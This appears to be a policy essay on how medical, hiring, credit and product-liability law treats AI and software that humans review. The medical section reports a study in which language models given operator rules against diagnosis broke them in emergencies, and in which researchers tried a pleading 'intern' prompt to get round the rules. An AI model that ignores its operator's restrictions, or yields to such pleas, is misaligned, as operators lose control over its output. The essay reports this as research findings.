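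The revised version is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, at settings that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original. Staff still get many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, counted each of the model's repeated scores separately and found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Epic probably improved the model because independent researchers had exposed the original's weaknesses. The FDA's guidance came out in the same year as the new version, too late to explain much of the redesign.

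Some developers welcomed the stricter category. Suchi Saria, who runs the sepsis software company Bayesian Health, told MedTech Dive that poor products were making hospitals slower to adopt credible ones. A developer that expects to pass a review can benefit from it because weaker competitors may fail. The FDA's first authorisation went to Prenosis, whose sepsis score uses 22 measurements, including breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, according to MedTech Dive.

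### Language models told to stay within the rules

Developers of conventional software can decide in advance what it will display, but a language model composes a new answer each time, so its developer can't be sure that the output will stay within the exemption. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep output within the exemption, using the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

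The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it, because it did not qualify as a device. They told it that it could support a professional's decisions but must not replace or direct their judgement. They added that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

They then wrote scenarios from five specialties. In each, they asked the model first about preventive care and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, the user pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support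 devices*, reports how often the final answers broke the rules.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

On preventive questions, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, then replaced the text with a refusal. The intern's plea, which the researchers intended as a way around the rules, produced fewer violations than the plain question about an emergency. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that giving the models several examples of permitted answers also failed to keep them within the rules.

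Breaking the rules was not necessarily bad for the patient. If a tool followed its instructions and did not recommend an ambulance during a cardiac arrest, the patient might die. The preprint describes all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, but this seems inconsistent with its own list of recommendations, which includes aspirin from Llama-3 for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose, and doctors normally withhold it in a suspected stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding. An answer can therefore resemble a device's output without being as reliable as a device should be.

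The study tested only instructions, which are the easiest way to constrain a model. A company selling to hospitals could also train the model further, or use a separate program to block forbidden answers. The FDA's new policy on single recommendations would not have solved the problem, because the violations occurred in emergencies, where the exemption still doesn't apply. Weissman suggests the FDA might instead authorise language models for general decision support, though he says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across so many uses.

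Producing device-like output does not by itself make a general-purpose model a medical device in law, because the legal category depends largely on the use the maker intends. Most developers say that doctors should not use their models to make clinical decisions. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, have prohibited tailored medical advice since October 2025 unless a licensed professional is involved. Doctors use these models anyway. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* cites a figure of 72 per cent of physicians reporting AI use in their practice in 2026, much of it on consumer tools. A company that builds a hospital product on the same model would find it harder to argue that its product is not a medical device, since it plainly intends a medical use.

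GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now several generations old. Newer models follow instructions better and might break the rules less often if someone repeated the experiment. But without such instructions, models have become less likely to include a medical disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put medical questions to successive models and counted the answers that included one. The proportion fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to just under 1 per cent in 2025. Better models may need fewer warnings, but developers who disclaim medical use in their terms now have products that seldom tell users about that disclaimer.

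### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

The exemption rests on the assumption that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation will reject a bad one. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came with an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the program. The researchers also built deliberately biased programs, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

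Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from the standard program raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Advice from a biased program lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation. The explanations may have helped slightly, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with explanations, most clinicians did not recognise that the biased program was basing its diagnosis on the wrong features.

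These figures allow a rough calculation of how often a program could be biased before it did more harm than good. Let p be the share of patients for whom it gives biased advice. With explanations, the average effect on accuracy is zero when

4.4(1 − p) = 9.1p,

which gives a p of about 33 per cent. Without explanations the equivalent figure is about 20 per cent. Many programs do better than that, so advice can improve care on average even if doctors are poor at catching its mistakes. But the benefit then comes from the program's accuracy, which the exemption does not require anyone to prove to a regulator.

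An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some explanations highlighted the relevant part of the image, and others compared the image with similar ones from earlier patients. Highlighting made the physicians more accurate when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation.

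Both experiments used image-reading programs, which the exemption does not cover, and a highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to check than a published dosing rule. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tests software closer to the kind the exemption was meant for. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice containing deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

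Real programs are seldom wrong in half of all cases, so the trial exaggerates how often doctors would face an error. It may also understate how easily they would miss one, because a doctor who has repeatedly received good advice has less reason to check the next recommendation. None of these participants had a real patient to examine. On balance, the experiments suggest that being able to review advice is much weaker protection than the statute assumes.

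A developer could make the review more meaningful by asking doctors for their own opinion first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The design therefore reduced deference without improving judgement. It also takes time that a busy clinic may not have. The American exemption does not require this step or reward developers for adding it.

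Doctors may also become worse at checking AI advice as they get used to having it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the specialists found a growth in 28.4 per cent before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, an exemption that relies on doctors' independent judgement gradually weakens that judgement.

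### Wellness products and chatbots for patients

A company that sells directly to the public can't use the exemption for advice to professionals. It can instead describe its product as a general wellness product, one that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. The FDA widened the wellness category after its dispute with WHOOP, but Danzis and Dworkin note that it kept one firm limit on hardware. Even a glucose sensor with tiny needles falls outside the policy, however the company describes it.

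The policy also limits what a product can tell its user. When a reading is outside the range for general wellness, a wearable may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not call the reading abnormal, name a disease or recommend a treatment. A company with a blood-pressure watch therefore has a reason to make its warnings vague. Vague warnings may spare healthy people a fright if the watch is inaccurate, but if it is accurate, someone with dangerously high blood pressure may receive a message too mild to prompt them to act. Danzis and Dworkin also point out that a company may not claim that its clinical-looking numbers are clinically accurate, even if it has validated them.

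Neither of the FDA's January 2026 guidance documents directly addresses medical chatbots for patients or doctors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health that month, saying that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, want the FDA to intervene. They argue that ChatGPT Health is a medical device despite OpenAI's statement, because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care.

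If the FDA accepted that argument, OpenAI could not avoid device regulation by improving the explanations, because the user is a patient. It would have to seek authorisation, restrict what the chatbot discusses or persuade the agency not to enforce the rules. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a similar case about chatbots that imitate therapists, citing documented harms that include suicides. They would judge these products by what they do, so a disclaimer would help the developer much less. But people bring medical and emotional problems to almost any capable chatbot, so a test based on use alone could make every general model a medical device.

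### Woebot's closure and UpDoc's clearance

Woebot was a chatbot that offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The company's staff wrote its replies in advance, which gave them far more control over what it said than a developer has over a language model. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Alison Darcy, the founder, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also wanted to use language models, which the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate.

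If Darcy's account is right, a strict legal category removed a relatively cautious product from the market. People who had used Woebot could turn to general chatbots that had never sought FDA review and gave much less predictable answers. But Darcy had an interest in blaming the regulator, and Woebot also faced competition from those same chatbots, which many people could use for free. The FDA has authorised other mental health software, such as Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that it cleared in 2024. Authorisation doesn't guarantee commercial success, either. Pear Therapeutics obtained it for three treatment apps but still went bankrupt in 2023, after insurers were reluctant to pay for them.

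A language model with a defined medical job can also pass FDA review. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a language-model device from UpDoc, which helps people with diabetes manage their medication. FDA guidance gives software that calculates insulin doses for patients as an example of a device, so a product of that kind is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption for advice to doctors. UpDoc's clearance is weaker evidence that a chatbot that answers any question could pass, because the FDA normally authorises a device for a specific purpose.

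Some evidence suggests that a product of this type can help patients. In a Stanford trial of an earlier voice assistant for adjusting insulin, Nayak and colleagues (2023) followed 32 people with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Those with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while most of those receiving ordinary care had not reached it by the end. The trial was too small to detect rare dangerous errors, and it predated UpDoc's language-model device.

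In Europe, a doctor's involvement does less to keep software out of the strict category. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, software that only informs a diagnosis or treatment is by default at least a Class IIa device, and it moves to a higher class if an error could cause serious harm. Developers therefore gain less by presenting a program as an adviser, though how the law treats it still depends on the purpose they state. At least one system that uses a language model has met the European requirements. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that Prof. Valmed, which uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated collection of guidelines and research, was approved as a Class IIb device in 2025.

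A medical device can pass review without proof that it benefits patients. Many American devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so a new product can have the same gaps in its evidence as an older one. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that 24 per cent had no clinical performance study and that only 2 per cent of the studies were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that researchers later found developers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for their effect on patients' health.

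## Hiring and credit: scores that a person signs off

When software scores job applicants, many of the employer's legal duties depend on what the recruiter does with the scores. Some of a lender's duties work the same way. Suppose a company buys a program that reads CVs and rates each applicant from 0 to 100. If the program automatically rejects everyone below 60, almost every law on the subject applies. If a recruiter looks at the ratings and chooses whom to interview, the company may have far fewer duties, although it runs the same code and may reject the same people. A recruiter with several hundred applications for one job may know little more about each applicant than a name and a score.

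### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, applies when three conditions are met (Verfassungsblog, 2023). There must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed.

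SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only prepared information and lenders made the decisions. It calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. One of them refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase some of the data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret.

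The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under these rules and the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen.

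The Court treated the calculation of the score as the decision. No human took part in that step, so the Court did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read the file. An employee's later approval therefore does little to help the firm that supplied the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never objects.

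But the ruling makes a supplier's duties depend on its customers' behaviour. The same score may count as a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but only as information at a bank that weighs it against income and savings. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not decisive on its own. A lender could make that true by giving its staff more to consider, or could write it into a policy document without changing how staff decide.

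Later cases have extended the ruling. Two weeks after it, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to a program developed by the public employment service to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had accepted that the service's advisers made the decisions. The higher court sent the case back because the program's estimate could itself be the decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. In February 2025 the EU Court ruled on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

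SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which people can check for themselves. The court case may only have hastened a design change that SCHUFA already wanted, since it had begun a campaign for greater transparency before the ruling, after years of public criticism.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting people or assessing their creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not materially influence decisions (European Commission, *Article 6*). The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can't be exempt.

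Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work. Programs that score applicants or borrowers do this, so most of them don't qualify for the exemption, even if a person signs off on the result.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A human reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. A system that gives a clerk the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a particular case is not. If the Commission keeps this position and the courts agree, the human veneer that Yew and colleagues described will not take a hiring tool out of the high-risk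 category. A firm could still use that veneer to argue that the Act does not apply at all.

The draft also addresses firms that split a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, a second compare them with the job description and a third sort the results into folders. The Commission would judge the three together if their combined output materially influenced who got the job. The same would apply to AI agents that pass work to one another.

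| Exempt under the Commission's draft examples | High-risk under the draft examples |
| --- | --- |
| Organising CVs in a database that recruiters search | Ranking candidates, even if recruiters can override the ranking |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Combining records into a risk score for each applicant |
| Scheduling interviews | Scoring applicants' answers to decide whom to interview |

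These examples leave developers some room to redesign a product so that it stays exempt. If a recruiter searches a CV database for "accountant" and gets 300 results, the software has to put them in some order. Sorting them by date would probably keep the database exempt, but sorting them by fit for the job would count as ranking. Choosing dates lets the developer avoid the stricter duties, and it removes the program's assessment of applicants from the process. The recruiter may then read the first 30 CVs and ignore the rest, which is not much fairer to the applicants.

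In credit, the boundary depends partly on whom the system assesses. Under the draft, a program that assesses a company's accounts is not high-risk. Because the company is the loan's main beneficiary, this holds even if the program also checks an owner who guarantees the loan and could lose a home if the company doesn't repay it.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Yew and colleagues note that Sandra Wachter and other scholars have criticised this self-assessment. National authorities can check the assessment afterwards and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but only if they know the system exists.

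### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the requirement, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of Article 6(3) but shortened the registration form. Providers still have to state which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A rejected applicant or a journalist can find out that a firm claimed an exemption but not the firm's reasons, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

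The start date for registration is unclear. The duty formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify hiring and credit tools as high-risk, including Article 6(3), until 2 December 2027. A provider could argue that until then it has no Article 6(3) exemption to register.

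A transitional rule makes the delay matter more. If a firm puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if the firm later changes the design significantly. (Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The firm can keep selling new copies of the old design without meeting those duties. This gives it a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if a change would make the tool fairer. Most software firms update their products often, so competition may push many of them into significant changes that end the exemption within a few years. A lender that has used the same scoring model for a decade could remain exempt much longer.

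### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The law covers tools used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties if one says it gives the score less weight.

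Weights are easy to manipulate. Suppose an employer gives the program's score a weight of 30 per cent and two staff ratings 35 per cent each. The employer could argue that the law does not apply because the score carries less weight than either rating. But the program still largely determines the ranking if its scores range from 0 to 100 while the staff rate everyone between 70 and 80, because the score can then move an applicant's total by 30 points and each staff rating by only 3.5.

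For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, to see how the employers had responded.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Nobody can calculate from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, or may be ignoring its duties. If 5 per cent of the employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, almost all of those complied, but if half used one, about nine in ten of those failed to comply. The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance". The students also did not apply for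 the jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants later.

The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but, because of the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. This is a rare documented case of the law changing how an employer hired, though the employer kept the tools out of the city rather than improving them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

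The published audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. American regulators tend to look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below that level. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because the city can fine the employer at most about $547,500 a year by the paper's estimate, whereas a published audit could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

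Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024. They tried to find every report rather than sampling employers, so the higher number does not show that compliance had improved.

The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors called its enforcement "ineffective", criticising how it handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. They also found that the city's helpline misdirected most of their test calls about hiring tools. An employer deciding in 2024 whether to comply could reasonably have expected that the city would never contact it.

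### "Controlling" factors in Colorado and California

Workday, which sells recruitment software to large employers, has promoted state bills that would regulate a tool only if it were a "controlling" factor in a decision. This narrow test has some merit, because it would spare employers from auditing software that only tidies up applications. But it would also let an employer avoid regulation by saying that the recruiter was in control, since the recruiter formally makes every decision even when following all of the software's recommendations.

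Derek Mobley is suing Workday for discrimination. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue, reasoning that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. In 2025 she allowed older applicants to pursue their age claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

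Colorado chose a much broader test in its 2024 AI law. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result. Nearly every scoring tool meets that description. The law's breadth made it unpopular with business, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Negotiations over a narrower replacement continued into 2026.

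California has adopted two different tests. Its privacy agency's rules, which employers must follow from January 2027, apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft also covered tools that were a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected. To stay outside the rules, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that help a person decide, so an employer can't avoid them by adding a reviewer.

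The table applies these tests to the invented CV program.

| Test | Program rejects automatically | Recruiter nearly always follows the score | Recruiter gives the score no more weight than other criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| New York City | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs everything else | Not covered |
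| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Depends on the quality of the review | Not covered if the review is genuine |
| "Controlling" factor | Covered | Disputed | Not covered |

American lenders gain less from adding a human reviewer than employers do. Federal credit law entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Adding a loan officer therefore doesn't solve the problem for a lender that cannot explain its model's scores.

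### How often reviewers overrule the score

A human reviewer can protect applicants only by sometimes overruling the program, which can be very rare in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time and fear of having to justify the change to a supervisor.

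A low reversal rate might mean that the program was nearly always right, but it also limits how many of the program's mistakes reviewers can correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 people a program rejects should have been accepted, and reviewers reverse one rejection in 100. Even if every reversal is correct, they fix only one of the 10 mistakes.

Experiments on hiring suggest that reviewers miss unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones, much as doctors miss wrong medical advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90 per cent of cases. They were not professional recruiters filling their own vacancies, but they also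 had far fewer applications to review than recruiters do.

Overriding test scores more often isn't always better for applicants or employers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over highly rated ones hired employees who left sooner. These managers seem to have acted on their own biases or mistakes more often than on information the test had missed. But the study measured how long employees stayed, and a test that predicts this well could still be unfair to some groups.

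An employer could learn more by hiding the score from recruiters for a random sample of applications and comparing their choices with those of recruiters who saw it. If the choices differed, the score was influencing them, whatever weight company policy gave it. The employer could then follow up the people hired by each group to help judge whether that influence was useful. None of these laws requires such a test, and an employer that had told New York City its tool carried little weight would have a good reason not to run one, because the results could contradict that claim.

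## Selling access instead of a product

Most leading chatbots run on their developers' servers, so the developers can argue that they provide a service rather than a product and are liable only for carelessness. That argument will soon lose most of its force for new software in the EU. American courts are still divided over it.

### Why software was hard to classify

Product liability law developed around objects such as bottles and cars. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) explains that the EU's 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity but did not mention software. The European Commission said in the late 1980s that software was included, but its opinion did not bind the courts, and lawyers continued to disagree.

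A 1996 English case shows how odd the results could be. St Albans council set its tax too low because a program it had bought from the computer company ICL overstated the number of local taxpayers. Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the appeal judges, remarked that a disk with a program on it counts as goods, but the program alone does not. ICL's employee had installed the program and taken the disk away, so on this view the council had received no goods. The council still won because it had a contract with ICL, but a bystander injured by a faulty program would have no contract to rely on.

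A second difficulty is that software often harms people by giving them bad information. Sharkey describes Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, in which people fell severely ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. A US appeals court dismissed their product liability claims against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021 in VI v KRONE-Verlag, holding that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a pilot uses a chart directly, much like an instrument. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph could be compared to either the chart or the book.

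Courts also exempted services from strict liability, mainly to protect doctors, architects and others who use their judgement for a particular client. Sharkey reports that some courts therefore ask whether the seller mass-produced the item or tailored it. A leading summary of American law treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service. By that test, ChatGPT looks like a product because everyone uses the same underlying program. An agent trained on one law firm's documents looks more like a service.

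A developer can argue that its AI system is not a product because every user gets a different conversation. A California state court accepted a similar argument about social media, reasoning that a product is "a static thing" and that users did not experience the platforms uniformly. A federal court in California, handling similar claims, examined the platforms' features one at a time and treated several as products.

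Hosted access strengthens the developer's argument that it sells a service, because the customer receives no copy of the program, usually pays by the month, and uses software that the developer can change at any time. However, no professional exercises judgement over each answer, and the danger to the user may be the same as with a downloaded copy.

### One chatbot in three forms

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for children through a website, as a downloadable program, and inside a talking toy. Each version gives a child the same dangerous suggestion.

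| Law | Hosted | Downloaded | Built into a toy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive of 1985 | Probably a service | Disputed | The toy is a product |
| EU directive of 2024 | Product | Product | The toy and the chatbot are both covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Outside | Outside | The toy is a product |
| US state law | Disputed | Disputed, but more likely a product if mass-marketed | The toy is a product |

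The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a "tangible item" that results from a method of production. The Act lets ministers make safety rules but does not govern who pays for an injury, so its row in the table shows only which forms those rules can cover. They cannot cover a chatbot that is only software, so a company could avoid them by selling the chatbot without the toy, although other British laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, might still apply.

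Britain's 1987 liability Act covers goods and electricity, and it raises much the same arguments about software as the EU's old directive. Michot and Kristensen note that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is consulting on changes. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU's new rules but had made no significant progress by June.

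Even the toy was a harder case under the older laws than the table suggests. Many talking toys send the child's words to a model on a remote server. If that model gave a harmful answer, the toymaker could say that the toy itself had worked and the fault was in someone else's service, or that the fault appeared only after the sale.

### Hosted software under the 2024 directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. According to the preamble, this applies whether the software sits on the user's device, runs in the cloud or reaches the user through a subscription. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The one general exclusion for software covers free and open-source programs supplied outside commercial activity.

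The directive doesn't cover ordinary services, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it. One of the preamble's examples is a voice assistant that controls other products. If the toymaker supplied the remote chatbot, or agreed to its use, the toymaker is liable for the chatbot's defects, and the injured child's family can also claim against the chatbot's developer. A toymaker that pays compensation could try to recover the money from the developer. A small software firm can have the toymaker waive this right in their contract, but it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the child.

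That ban on limiting liability matters for hosted products in general. Selling access gives a developer a continuing contract with each user, and American terms of use often cap what the company will pay. OpenAI's American terms, for example, have set the limit at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the past year. Such a cap has no effect on a claim under the directive. A long list of warnings doesn't shield the developer of a defective product from liability either.

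The directive's preamble keeps the older cases' distinction between information and products. It states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, and that the horseradish ruling therefore still protects the developer. A claimant could reply that the program composed the answer, and that the directive covers harm software causes when it runs. The preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This favours the claimant, but courts will have to decide how broadly it applies.

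### Updates and the maker's control

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does so. A company that hosts a model can change it at any time, so it stays responsible as long as it offers the model.

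Control also affects what the company should have known. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If it no longer controls the product, that means the knowledge available when the product went on sale. But a company still controls a model it hosts, so later knowledge counts too, and the company may lose the defence once researchers learn how to find the flaw.

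This gives a developer a reason to give up control, as Napster's successors did. Suppose a chatbot would cause €10 million of harm over its life, half from flaws that experts could have found at launch and half from flaws that only later research could reveal. A firm that hands over copies it cannot update pays €5 million for the first half and has a defence to the rest. A firm that hosts the chatbot is exposed to all €10 million, but it can also make repairs. If €1 million of monitoring and repairs halves the harm, hosting costs the firm €6 million. Giving up control would save the firm €1 million, but users would suffer twice as much harm. Keeping control is cheaper only if the repairs prevent more than €6 million of harm.

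The figures are invented, and few developers are likely to give up their subscription income for such a saving. Some member states also limit the defence. Finland doesn't allow it at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but other EU laws on product safety and cybersecurity may. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, a court must presume that the product is defective.

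The directive does remove one reason not to make repairs. A product is not defective merely because its maker later releases a better version, and an update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective. Henderson and colleagues had worried that repairs to a chatbot might count against its developer under American law.

Proving a defect in a hosted model would be very difficult without the developer's records, because nobody else can rerun the version that gave the answer. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or the link between defect and injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Sweden and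 Finland have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, as Faegre Drinker notes, which may make the second presumption easier to obtain there.

Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal files. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify for it by themselves. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hosted hiring tool would therefore have to rely on other laws.

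### When the new rules begin

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive continued to cover products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026, changed the wording to "after 8 December". Some legal guides from around that time still give the earlier wording.

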